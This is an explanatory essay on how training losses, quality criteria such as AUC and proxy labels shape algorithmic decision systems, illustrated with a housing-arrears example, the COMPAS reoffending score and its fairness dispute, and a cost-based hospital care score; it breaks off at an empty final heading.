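# How the quality measure used in training shapes an algorithmic decision system before it is deployed

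## How a quality score steers a system before it is used

An algorithmic decision system is software that computes a single value, usually a score or a class, from facts about a person or thing. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, insurers to sort drivers, and courts in parts of the United States to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Experts wrote the rules of some of these systems by hand. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from past cases.

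Developers then check how good the derived rules are with a quality criterion, an automated measure that scores candidate versions of the system on past cases whose outcomes are on record. They compute it many times during development, each time keeping the version that scores best. The criterion therefore shapes the system long before anyone relies on it for a decision, and a badly chosen criterion leads to flaws in the finished system.

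Not all software depends on a quality measure. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig (2018) contrasts systems that learn their rules from data with route planners. A route planner solves an exactly stated problem (given a map and two addresses, find the shortest route), and computer scientists can often prove that its answer is correct, or at least within a fixed factor of the best one. A learned system has no such proof because it is usually a heuristic, a method that tends to work, and only test data can show how well.

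### Building a score, step by step

Suppose a housing association's few debt advisers have time to phone 300 households a year. The association's aim for the system is for these calls to reach the tenants who would otherwise lose their homes.

The association has no record of who was in danger of losing a home, but it does have ten years of rent accounts. The developers therefore use an outcome they can look up, which is whether a tenant fell two months behind with the rent in the following year. This is the label (also called the target variable), the recorded outcome in past cases that a model learns to predict. Arrears are a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly. Hospitals make the same kind of substitution when they use a patient's costs to represent medical need. The association's proxy is sensible but imprecise, because some seasonal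 workers fall behind every winter and catch up by May, while some tenants in real trouble borrow from relatives, pay on time and then give up their homes.

Next come the weights. The developers write the score as a sum, with so many points for each late payment, so many for a drop in income and so many off for each year of tenancy, and they leave the numbers open. A training algorithm fills them in. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the resulting predictions with the labels, and moves the weights a little in whichever direction brings the two closer. The quantity it reduces in this way is the loss:

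$$\hat{w}(c)=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{w,c}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

$x_i$ stands for the facts about tenant $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that tenant fell behind and 0 otherwise. The model $f$ has weights $w$ and settings $c$, which are explained below. $L$ is the penalty for a single prediction, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label.

The loss is often not the measure that developers care about. In pure optimisation, minimising the function is the whole goal. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, gives the example of $(x-3)^2$, which is smallest at $x=3$. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville explain in *How Learning Differs from Pure Optimization*, a section of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that machine learning developers care about some performance measure P on test cases but reduce a different quantity, "in the hope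 that doing so will improve P".

One reason for the detour is practical. Suppose the association pairs each tenant who fell behind with each tenant who did not, and its criterion is the share of pairs in which the model scores the first tenant higher. This is the AUC, among the most popular measures in the field. It changes only when two tenants trade places in the ranking, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on it and gives the training algorithm no direction for the next adjustment. Squared error, by contrast, changes with every small adjustment.

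Loss and criterion can also disagree about which of two candidates is better. Four tenants are enough to show it:

| Tenant | Fell behind? | Candidate A predicts | Candidate B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | no | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Candidate A has the lower loss, with a mean squared error of 0.14 compared with 0.20 for candidate B. But A ranks tenant 3, who paid, above tenant 2, who did not, so it orders only three of the four pairs correctly. B orders all four correctly, so developers who select by AUC will choose it, even though its predictions are all close to one half.

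The training algorithm does not choose the settings $c$, such as which variables to include or how strongly to penalise large weights. Performance on the training cases cannot settle these choices, because a more flexible model can fit those cases at least as well even when it has found no real pattern. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh illustrate this with a line whose slope is free to vary. It can never fit the training data worse than a flat line, even if the data are random noise, because its slope can always be set to zero.

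Developers therefore hold back some past cases, the held-out data, and score the candidates on those. *Learning Issues*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the general principle: the usual measure of success in learning is performance on new data. For reoffending scores, Krafft and Zweig, in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, describe a test on people whose later conduct the tester knows and the machine does not. In symbols, with $Q$ for the quality criterion and $C$ for the settings under trial:

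$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ Q\big(f_{\hat{w}(c),\,c}\,;\ D_{\text{held-out}}\big)$$

The training problem sits inside this one, since each candidate setting needs its own fitted weights before anybody can score it.

Held-out cases become a less reliable test if they are checked too often. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a researcher trains on 900 items, tests on the remaining 100, and gets 64% right where an existing method gets 68%. The researcher then notices a setting that could be changed. If the researcher tries enough settings, one of them will close the four-item gap by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the past cases into three portions, one for fitting the weights, one for tuning the settings and one for a final test, which is ideally run only once. Alex's *Evaluating Machine Learning Models (Chollet)*, a set of notes on a textbook by François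 Chollet, calls tuning "a form of learning itself", with the score on the tuning portion as its feedback signal.

The last step is acceptance. The association might have required in the contract that the AUC reach at least 0.75 on the final test. If the best candidate meets that requirement, the advisers get their list. Otherwise, the developers go back to an earlier step.

### Loops inside loops

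Developers build the system in nested loops. In the innermost loop, a machine changes the weights to reduce the loss. In the next, a program or a person tunes the settings. In the outermost, people choose the algorithm, the data and sometimes the label, look at the score, and start again if it disappoints them. If the association's developers try 50 settings and each training run takes 10,000 steps, the weights change half a million times, and the same column in the rent accounts guides every change.

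Zweig describes the quality measure as feedback, using risk scores for reoffending as an example. Designers decide which facts about a person are probably linked to reoffending. The computer then tries out different weights for these facts, calculates a risk for everyone in the data set, and receives feedback on how well the resulting ranking matches who reoffended. The feedback is better when more of the known reoffenders are near the top. The computer keeps the weighting that does best and applies it to new people. Zweig compares this with a small child who learns what "hot" and "warm" mean from unpleasant surprises, and is too cautious at one age and too bold at the next.

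The sketch gets the main mechanism right, although it merges the loss and the criterion into one number and most real systems keep them separate. The comparison with the child is useful partly because the child and the computer learn of their mistakes differently. A child who touches a hot cup feels the mistake directly, while the computer is corrected through a record that somebody decided to keep. If that record is about the wrong thing, training will not reveal the error.

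The loops that people run are harder to study, because developers seldom publish their failed versions. One partial record comes from leaked slides about SKYNET, a system for finding terrorist couriers in phone data from 55 million people. Zweig, Wenzelburger and Krafft (2018) reconstruct the steps in *On Chances and Risks of Security Related Algorithmic Decision Making Systems*. The designers set the threshold so that the system would catch half of the handful of known couriers. The first version had a false-alarm rate of 0.18%, or about 99,000 people. The designers then added people merely suspected of terrorism to the known cases and trained the system again, and the rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. This was a great improvement by that measure, but the false-alarm rate does not show that the longer list had also changed whom the system was looking for.

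### Loops that begin after deployment

Writers on algorithms more often use "feedback loop" for a process in which a decision changes the world, the changed world produces new data, and the new data influence later decisions. For example, when police patrol a district, their presence leads them to record more crime there, so they patrol it more. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on such effects and sorted the loops by which part of the process the decision affects.

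| Loop | What the decision changes | Example given by Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who turns up to use the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that serves them badly |
| Individual | the person's real characteristics | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | the recorded facts about the person | A borrower repays a loan and gets a better credit score |
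| ML model | which cases enter the training data | A hiring program receives data only on the skills of people who got the job |
| Outcome | the outcome itself | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

All five feedback loops described by Pagan and colleagues start with a decision, whereas the loops within development do not need one. Their diagram shows model development as a single block that takes in past cases and produces a prediction rule. Training, tuning and selection all happen inside that block. Retraining alone does not create one of their feedback loops either. If new cases enter the data regardless of what the system decided about them, Pagan and colleagues call it an open-loop system with memory.

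The housing association could have both problems. If an adviser's phone call keeps a tenant out of arrears, next year's data will record that the tenant paid, and a retrained model may then rate similar tenants as safe. This is an outcome loop, and it takes a year or more to show. The error from using arrears as a loose proxy is in the model before any calls are made. The later loops do not always make matters worse. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender at first underestimated one group's interest, and the feature loop gradually removed the error. In another, a sampling loop cut a group from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The error from a wrong label does not change over time in this way, so monitoring a deployed system for drift will not find it.

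### How a criterion becomes hard to replace

Lock-in occurs when a chosen criterion persists because the system, its evaluation and its rivals all depend on that criterion. The association can reach lock-in without making any further mistake.

Training adjusts a model's weights only in ways that bring its predictions closer to the labels. If a seasonal worker who will catch up in spring and a tenant who has lost a job for good both fell behind on rent, they have the same label, so telling them apart does not lower the loss. Variables useful only for that distinction end up with weights near zero, and developers may drop them altogether during tuning. The finished score keeps the distinctions that lower the loss. If it gives the seasonal worker and the unemployed tenant the same number, changing the threshold later will not separate them.

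Testing does not reveal a flaw in the criterion if it uses the same criterion. The labels for the held-out tenants come from the same rent accounts as the training labels, so a high score is good evidence that the model predicts arrears among people outside the training data, but it is no evidence about lost homes. Held-out testing is fairly reliable for checking how well a model predicts the label on new data. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) analysed more than a hundred machine learning competitions in which participants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set and were ranked at the end on a second, untouched set. They found little sign of substantial overfitting to the first set. But comparing two sets can reveal only differences between them, so it misses a flaw in a label that both sets share.

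The quality measure can also put competing products at a disadvantage. If a firm offers a system that predicts which tenants will leave against their will, built on other records, the association will probably compare it with the old system on the figure it already has, the AUC for arrears. The new system may well lose because it predicts something else. Research follows a similar rule. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, traces the field to the simple trick of splitting the data, ranking models on the test portion and letting their builders compete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's phrase "iron rule" to describe the result, that researchers now have to justify a new method largely by beating the best existing score. Critics invoke Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical measure becomes less reliable under competitive pressure.

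Researchers do replace benchmarks. They consider MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, more or less solved, since current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. They retired it because scores had little room left to improve. When a criterion measures the wrong thing but scores can still improve, researchers get no comparable signal that it needs replacing.

Organisations ordinarily retrain a model by running the same training loops on newer cases, with the same label and the same criterion. This updates the weights but leaves the criterion unchanged, even though swapping one loss for another may take only an afternoon.

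Continuous relearning has limits even for adjusting the weights. In *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen*, Zweig and Krafft consider it as a remedy for prejudices that have become fixed in code. They argue that it works for social media because users constantly give feedback on the selection by clicking on what they want to see. It works less well for credit, because a default can correct the system but an applicant the bank rejected can never show that they would have repaid.

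Lock-in can be technical or institutional. Technical lock-in means that the organisation lacks the means to change the criterion, usually because of missing records. If the association never noted why tenants left, it has no better label to train on and may have to collect data for years before it can switch. Better records can solve this problem. Institutional lock-in means that the organisation has a better label but doesn't adopt it, for example because the contract names the AUC, the advisers are used to the old risk classes, or the annual report needs a figure comparable with last year's. Zweig, Wenzelburger and Krafft observe a similar problem with switching a system off altogether, since by then bureaucracies have adapted to it, and commercial interests and budgets weigh against the change. Being able to retrain a system is therefore a poor reason to expect that anyone will, because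 institutional lock-in ends only when somebody with authority over the contract decides to reopen it.

### Can a system answer to more than one measure?

If Zweig and Krafft are right, the association cannot protect itself by using several criteria at once. They hold that, in principle, a system can only be assessed on one quality measure during training. In a footnote, the article with Wenzelburger similarly calls evaluation by a single measure "an intrinsic feature" of using computers to find an optimal system.

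Using a single score makes sense because, to pick a winner, a program must be able to tell which of any two candidates is better. Two scores may not settle that. Suppose candidate E misses 10 tenants who will fall behind on rent and causes 40 needless phone calls, while candidate F misses 15 and causes 10. Neither is better on both counts, so the program cannot choose between them by arithmetic alone.

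A weighted sum of the two kinds of error can rank E and F, with the lower score being better. If a missed tenant counts as much as five needless calls, E scores 90 and F scores 85, so F is better. If a missed tenant counts as much as ten, E scores 140 and F scores 160, so E is better. Zweig and Krafft discuss such sums in the same chapter, and remark that consumer groups, civil rights organisations and intelligence services would want very different weights. The claim therefore holds only in a weak form, because the one number the program optimises combines several concerns.

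The one-measure claim fits even less well when the choice involves constraints. The association could ask for the fewest needless calls among candidates that miss no more than 12 tenants. E would then win whatever a phone call costs. Pagan and colleagues suggest a design of this type, with fairness guarantees as constraints and performance as the objective. A defender of the claim can answer that the constraint and the objective still form a single measure, since one could give every candidate that fails the constraint a score of minus infinity. That is formally correct, but "one measure" then means only "one ordering of the candidates", and an ordering could reflect almost any mixture of values.

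The association could also choose by hand. The developers train a few dozen candidates and report missed tenants, needless calls and missed tenants over 65 for each. They remove every candidate that another beats on all three counts, and a committee picks from the rest. Programs for multi-objective search can produce such a shortlist automatically. Nobody ranks the candidates by a single number at any stage. The claim is therefore too strong for development as a whole, though it holds for any automated search that must return exactly one winner.

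The quality measure used in training still limits a committee that chooses among candidate systems. Each candidate was typically trained to reduce a single loss. If the label came from the rent accounts every time, the committee can choose how to balance missed tenants against needless calls, but no candidate will have been trained to distinguish a seasonal worker from a tenant about to lose a home. Zweig and Krafft recommend that organisations use several systems, built by different teams, to do justice to the variety of opinions. This would help if the teams also chose different labels. Teams that compete on the same benchmark are more likely to make the same mistake.

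## Reoffending scores: ranking pairs well or picking the right people

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial system that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it in the late 1990s. Agencies in states including California, Florida, New York and Wisconsin have used it when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing, parole and supervision. Zweig and Krafft note that some states use such scores after release to give scarce therapy places to the people at highest risk.

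A COMPAS score is only advisory, and for that reason Wisconsin's supreme court rejected a challenge to the system in *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016). Presentence reports that contain a score must warn the court that the company behind COMPAS has kept the weighting of factors secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, doubt that judges can use such advice well. A judge who does not know how many points a defendant received for age cannot sensibly adjust the total for something the database lacks, such as a place on a new drug treatment programme.

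### What is public about how COMPAS works

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes most of the steps. The label for the general score was a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. The full questionnaire has 137 questions, but most of them serve to plan treatment. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six. Some inputs combine several answers, and Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the score for violent crime. The guide gives that score as a weighted sum:

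$$\text{score}=-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{work and school problems}+w_5\,\text{non-compliance}$$

The weights are not in the guide, but an example shows roughly how large they are. A 51-year-old man has five earlier arrests for assault, other violence and weapons, the first at 33. His score for future violence is low, in the third of ten bands. If he were 25 and his first arrest had come at 16, the same record would put him in the eighth band, which counts as high.

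The bands are deciles. Northpointe ranks each raw score against a reference group of offenders and reports the tenth it falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The decile is a rank rather than a probability, so a 9 means that someone scored higher than about 80% of the reference group. The guide warns that if the reference group were very violent, a low decile would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

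The guide does not specify the loss Northpointe minimised to find the weights. Rudin and colleagues report that the company later described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. Logistic regression usually minimises the log loss, which is $-\ln q$ for a person who reoffended and $-\ln(1-q)$ for one who did not, where $q$ is the predicted probability of reoffending. Northpointe probably fitted COMPAS this way too, but this is an inference from the name of the method.

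The company reports a different quality measure, the AUC. The guide lists studies from Michigan, New York and California with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74, and it calls values from 0.70 to 0.75 moderate to strong. It cites values from 0.64 to 0.69 for a leading rival, the LSI-R. All these values come from tests of finished scores. The guide does not state which measure Northpointe used to choose among earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the AUC shaped the product.

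The AUC standard shaped how equivant defended its product, COMPAS. In 2018 an article in *Science Advances* reported that a scale with two questions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. The company objected to how the researchers had tested their scale, but welcomed the result as confirmation that COMPAS matched the "increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70". Once a field has settled on a single figure, even a finding that a much simpler scale does equally well can count in favour of the established product, which is a mild form of lock-in.

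### Two ways to grade the same ranking

In the AUC for a reoffending score, each pair consists of one person who reoffended and one who did not. Suppose $m$ reoffenders and $n$ other people stand in order of their scores, highest first, and the reoffenders occupy places $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_m$. The number of non-reoffenders standing above the $i$-th reoffender is $r_i-i$, and each of them makes one wrong pair. So, if no two people have the same score,

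$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i-i)}{m\,n}$$

Krafft and Zweig compare this with PPV_k, the share of reoffenders among the $k$ people with the highest scores, where $k$ is the number of reoffenders in the data. Their example has 100 people, ten of whom reoffend. The scattered ranking in the table is theirs, and the other two are added for comparison.

| Ranking | Places of the ten reoffenders | Correct pairs | AUC | PPV_k |
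|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60, 66 | 630 of 900 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Split | 1 to 6 and 97 to 100 | 540 of 900 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Near miss | 11 to 20 | 800 of 900 | 0.89 | 0% |

In the scattered ranking, the wrong pairs for each reoffender number 3, 3, 16, 16, 16, 29, 29, 51, 51 and 56, a total of 270 out of 900. Only two reoffenders are in the top ten. If a court treated those ten people as high-risk, it would be wrong about eight of them, compared with four under the split ranking. Yet a developer who selects by AUC would choose the scattered ranking, because its AUC is 0.70 and the split ranking's is 0.60, and the court would not learn that there had been an alternative.

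The two measures give different results because the AUC gives every pair the same weight, wherever it lies in the ranking. The reoffender in place 66 is far outside any plausible high-risk class but still ranks above 34 people who did not reoffend, which adds 34 correct pairs. When reoffending is rare, there are many such easy pairs. The top ten people in the near-miss ranking all did not reoffend, yet its AUC is 0.89. If the reoffenders held the same ten places in a list of 1,000 people, the AUC would be 0.99.

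The split ranking is still not better for every purpose. Its last four reoffenders are in the four lowest-risk places, which would be alarming if a court released people from the bottom of the list without further checks. Which ranking is better also depends on the size of the high-risk class. The top 20 people include six reoffenders in the split ranking and four in the scattered one, but from the top 36 onwards the scattered ranking includes more. PPV_k fixes the class at one size, $k$. Krafft and Zweig defend that size for courts by arguing that judges know roughly what $k$ is from years of statistics on the share of offenders who return.

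Krafft and Zweig then tested COMPAS, using data from the news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters had obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested during 2013 or 2014, and had looked up who faced new charges within two years. For crime of any kind, Krafft and Zweig confirmed an AUC of about 70%, but only around 50% of the people in the high-risk class had reoffended. For violent crime, the AUC was again about 70%, and about 20% of the high-risk class had reoffended. In their view, a group in which four out of five people do not commit the predicted crime should not be called high-risk.

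The gap between 70% and 20% is less bad than it looks, because the two measures have different baselines. A random order has an expected AUC of 50% whatever the crime, but its expected PPV_k is only the share of reoffenders in the data. In the 100-person example that share is 10%, so even the scattered ranking does twice as well as chance. The shares are also approximate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year data. The objection to the label "high-risk" still holds, because a judge who reads it is unlikely to think of a 20% chance.

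Counting how often a system ranks the better of two people first is the right test for some decisions. Krafft and Zweig give the example of an employer who must immediately choose one of two applicants for a post. The test also suits any choice of one person from a small group. A court's decisions are different because it could release every defendant on a given morning or none of them.

The AUC also suits a developer who does not yet know what threshold users will choose. Northpointe sells to jails, probation services and parole boards, which choose their own reference groups and respond to the scores differently. Because the AUC needs no threshold, Northpointe can use it to compare results across all of them. This advantage disappears once an agency has decided what to use the score for. If the agency has 40 therapy places, it can count how many of the 40 highest-scoring people in past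 data went on to reoffend. The count needs only scores and outcomes, so the agency can make it without seeing the secret weights, as Krafft and Zweig did.

### The fairness dispute as a choice between criteria

ProPublica had collected the data to look for racial bias. It treated scores of 5 and above as a prediction of reoffending and compared the errors for Black and white defendants. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, sets out the rates with the counts behind the false alarms:

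| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 to 10, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Scored 1 to 4, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score suggesting they would. Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test, and that what mattered was whether a score meant the same thing for everyone. Under this property, called calibration, if 60% of all people in band 8 reoffend, then about 60% of the Black defendants and 60% of the white defendants in that band should reoffend. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also defended COMPAS, and concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias.

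Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked COMPAS against both standards on the Broward County data and found that both sides had their facts right. The score was approximately calibrated, and its error rates differed widely between Black and white defendants. She then proved that a calibrated score generally cannot have equal error rates across groups that reoffend at different rates.

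Zweig and Krafft show why with two invented groups. Of 105 blue people, 45 reoffend, which is 43%. Of 135 yellow people, 45 reoffend, which is 33%. The designers want the labels to mean the same in both groups, with a reoffending rate of five in six for "high risk" and about 22% for "low risk". They can build the high-risk class by moving people into it in packets of six, five of whom reoffend. They stop after six packets from the blue group, when 15 reoffenders remain among 69 people, or 21.7%. The yellow group started at a lower rate, so they stop after four packets, when 25 reoffenders remain among 111 people, or 22.5%.

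Each packet puts one person who does not reoffend into the high-risk class, which is a false alarm. The blue group therefore has six false alarms among its 60 non-reoffenders (10%), while the yellow group has four among 90 (4.4%). Blue people make up 44% of the population but 60% of the false alarms. To raise the yellow rate to 10% without changing the mix in the high-risk class, the designers would have to move nine yellow packets instead of four. That would put all 45 yellow reoffenders in the high-risk class, so none of the yellow people labelled "low risk" would reoffend, compared with 22% of the blue people given that label.

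Chouldechova's formula covers the general case. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of reoffenders among its members in the high-risk class, FPR the share of its non-reoffenders in that class, and FNR the share of its reoffenders outside it. Then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

For the blue group this gives $0.75\times0.2\times0.667=0.10$, and for the yellow group $0.5\times0.2\times0.444=0.044$, the same rates as before. If two groups have the same PPV but different $p$, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward County data, $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

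The formula applies to a score with a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They ask for calibration in each group, and also that the average score of people who reoffend be equal across groups, and likewise the average score of people who do not. Call these two averages $y$ and $x$. In a calibrated group the average of all predicted probabilities equals $p$, so $(1-p)x+py=p$, which rearranges to

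$$x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Two groups with different values of $p$ can share the same $x$ and $y$ only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, which means perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score that nearly meets the conditions must be close to one of these two cases. Their theorem makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks unaided.

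Since no score can satisfy both sides, somebody has to decide which property matters more. Long argues that equal false alarm rates do not measure fairness. His example is a caving trip that is too dangerous for people over six feet tall, where the organisers know only the length of each person's stride. A given stride length implies the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman, but a larger share of the men under six feet than of the women under six feet will be excluded, because men are taller on average. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to turn away some women while taking men who were just as likely to be too tall. In court, a judge would have to detain white defendants at scores at which Black defendants go free. If a high score brought a cash benefit instead of detention, the same rule would make the benefit harder for Black defendants to get.

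Chouldechova considers the consequences for defendants. If everyone with a score of 5 or more served 12 months and everyone else served none, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average $12\times(0.449-0.235)$, or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants with no new arrest. Calibration does not reduce this gap. Equalising the false alarm rates while holding PPV at the white defendants' 59% would make the score miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% before. She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ somewhat between the groups, for example by using different cut-offs.

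Long and ProPublica disagree because Long compares defendants with the same score, while ProPublica compares defendants with the same later record. Long's comparison fits the judge's decision better, since the judge knows a defendant's score when deciding but not their later record. ProPublica's comparison better describes whom the mistakes harm.

Training may have favoured calibration over equal error rates before the dispute about COMPAS began. If Northpointe fitted COMPAS by ordinary logistic regression, training minimised the log loss, which is lowest on average when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. This would have pushed the scores towards calibration, though without guaranteeing it within each racial group, and nothing in the procedure promotes equal error rates. Developers can add a fairness measure to training, as Amsterdam did for its welfare screening, but they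 still have to choose which one.

### Arrests in place of offences

Every figure so far depends on a record of who reoffended, and no such record exists. Florida State University's *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010) counted new arrests in Broward County, ProPublica counted new charges, and some of the Michigan studies in Northpointe's guide counted convictions. All three are proxies for reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, according to which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people whom the data list as non-reoffenders may simply have escaped arrest. Wrongful arrests add errors in the other direction. Leaving those aside,

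$$P(\text{new arrest})=P(\text{new offence})\times P(\text{arrest}\mid\text{new offence})$$

A model that learns from arrests estimates the chance of reoffending multiplied by the chance of being caught, and it cannot separate the two. Suppose that 100 people return from prison to each of two districts and that 40 in each district reoffend. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first district, which is heavily patrolled, and a quarter in the second, so the data contain 20 new arrests from the first and 10 from the second. A score based only on district would be perfectly calibrated for arrests, at 20% and 10%. Its AUC for arrests, counting ties as half a correct pair, would be 0.60. Its AUC for actual offences would be 0.50, no better than chance.

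As with the rent accounts, switching to another quality measure does not help, because PPV_k, calibration and both error rates would all count the 30 uncaught reoffenders in the lightly patrolled district as people who had not reoffended. The inputs can have the same flaw. Northpointe told Rudin and colleagues that COMPAS computes its criminal history inputs from arrests. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests before and after the assessment, and the score will look accurate partly because the same policing produced both sets of arrests. Rudin and colleagues agree with a critic that convictions would be a better basis for risk scores. Using convictions would exclude some wrongful arrests but would still miss every unsolved crime.

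Nobody knows how large the effect is for COMPAS, because measuring it would require a record of the offences that police never solved. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect differences in who gets caught, and Chouldechova warns that tests of fairness on these data may then mislead. The impossibility proofs would still hold for arrests, but they would no longer show that the two standards conflict for offences. The same problem weakens Long's defence of calibration, since two defendants with the same score may be equally likely to be arrested again but not equally likely to commit a crime.

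Researchers have since adopted the arrest label too. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how ProPublica's data, which include the label, became a common benchmark for research on fair algorithms, largely because earlier papers had used the data. Researchers often report good results on the data without considering the complexities of criminal justice.

The maker, equivant, has meanwhile revised the product. Its undated *Behind-the-Scenes* presents COMPAS-R Core as a shorter assessment whose weights are clear and easy to explain, which would partly answer the complaint about secrecy. The account mentions no change to the label or the measure of quality.

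## Choosing patients for extra care by predicted cost

Hospitals record both what patients cost and how ill they are, so researchers can compare a score that predicts cost with patients' actual illness, whereas nobody can compare a reoffending score with the crimes that police never solved. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used both kinds of record to test a commercial score that predicted patients' costs and that hospitals treated as a measure of medical need (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019).

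The score selects people for high-risk care management programmes, which offer patients with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will gain most. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, which the company Optum sells.

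### Equal costs, unequal illness

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the next year.

The hospital automatically identified everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them. Obermeyer explained in the Commonwealth Fund interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* (2023) that the remaining patients, roughly the bottom half, were never considered.

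| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score (US dollars) | 5,147 | 4,995 |
| Average yearly cost in the top 5% of scores (US dollars) | 35,541 | 34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Northpointe claimed this kind of fairness for COMPAS. Yet at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier clinical research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

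To estimate how many places were at stake, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score would probably raise it less, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, and gave the vacated places only to Black patients, although some sick white patients were also below the threshold.

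### Why a more accurate score would not have helped

In the sample as a whole, Black patients cost 12% more than white patients. They were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Also matching patients on their particular illnesses reduces this gap by about a third.

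Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why people with insurance might still get less care, such as poor transport, jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

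A simple example shows how this gap in spending becomes a gap in illness. Suppose that white patients cost 3,000 dollars a year for each chronic condition, and that Black patients cost 1,800 dollars less than white patients with the same number of conditions. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give a score of 12,000 to white patients with 4 conditions and to Black patients with an average of 4.6. In general,

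$$\text{extra conditions at equal score}=\frac{\text{spending gap at equal illness}}{\text{cost of one more condition}}$$

This formula does not include the size of the prediction error. More data or a better algorithm would bring the predictions closer to the bills, but the difference is in the bills themselves.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the problem, because past bills and visits reveal who tends to get less care. In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined how the choice of inputs affects the selection of patients. The number of specialist visits last year, for instance, depends on how ill a patient is and how easily they get appointments. Both help predict cost, but getting appointments easily is not a reason to receive extra care. Developers who add every input that improves cost predictions on held-out data may therefore make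 the selection worse.

### One data set, three labels

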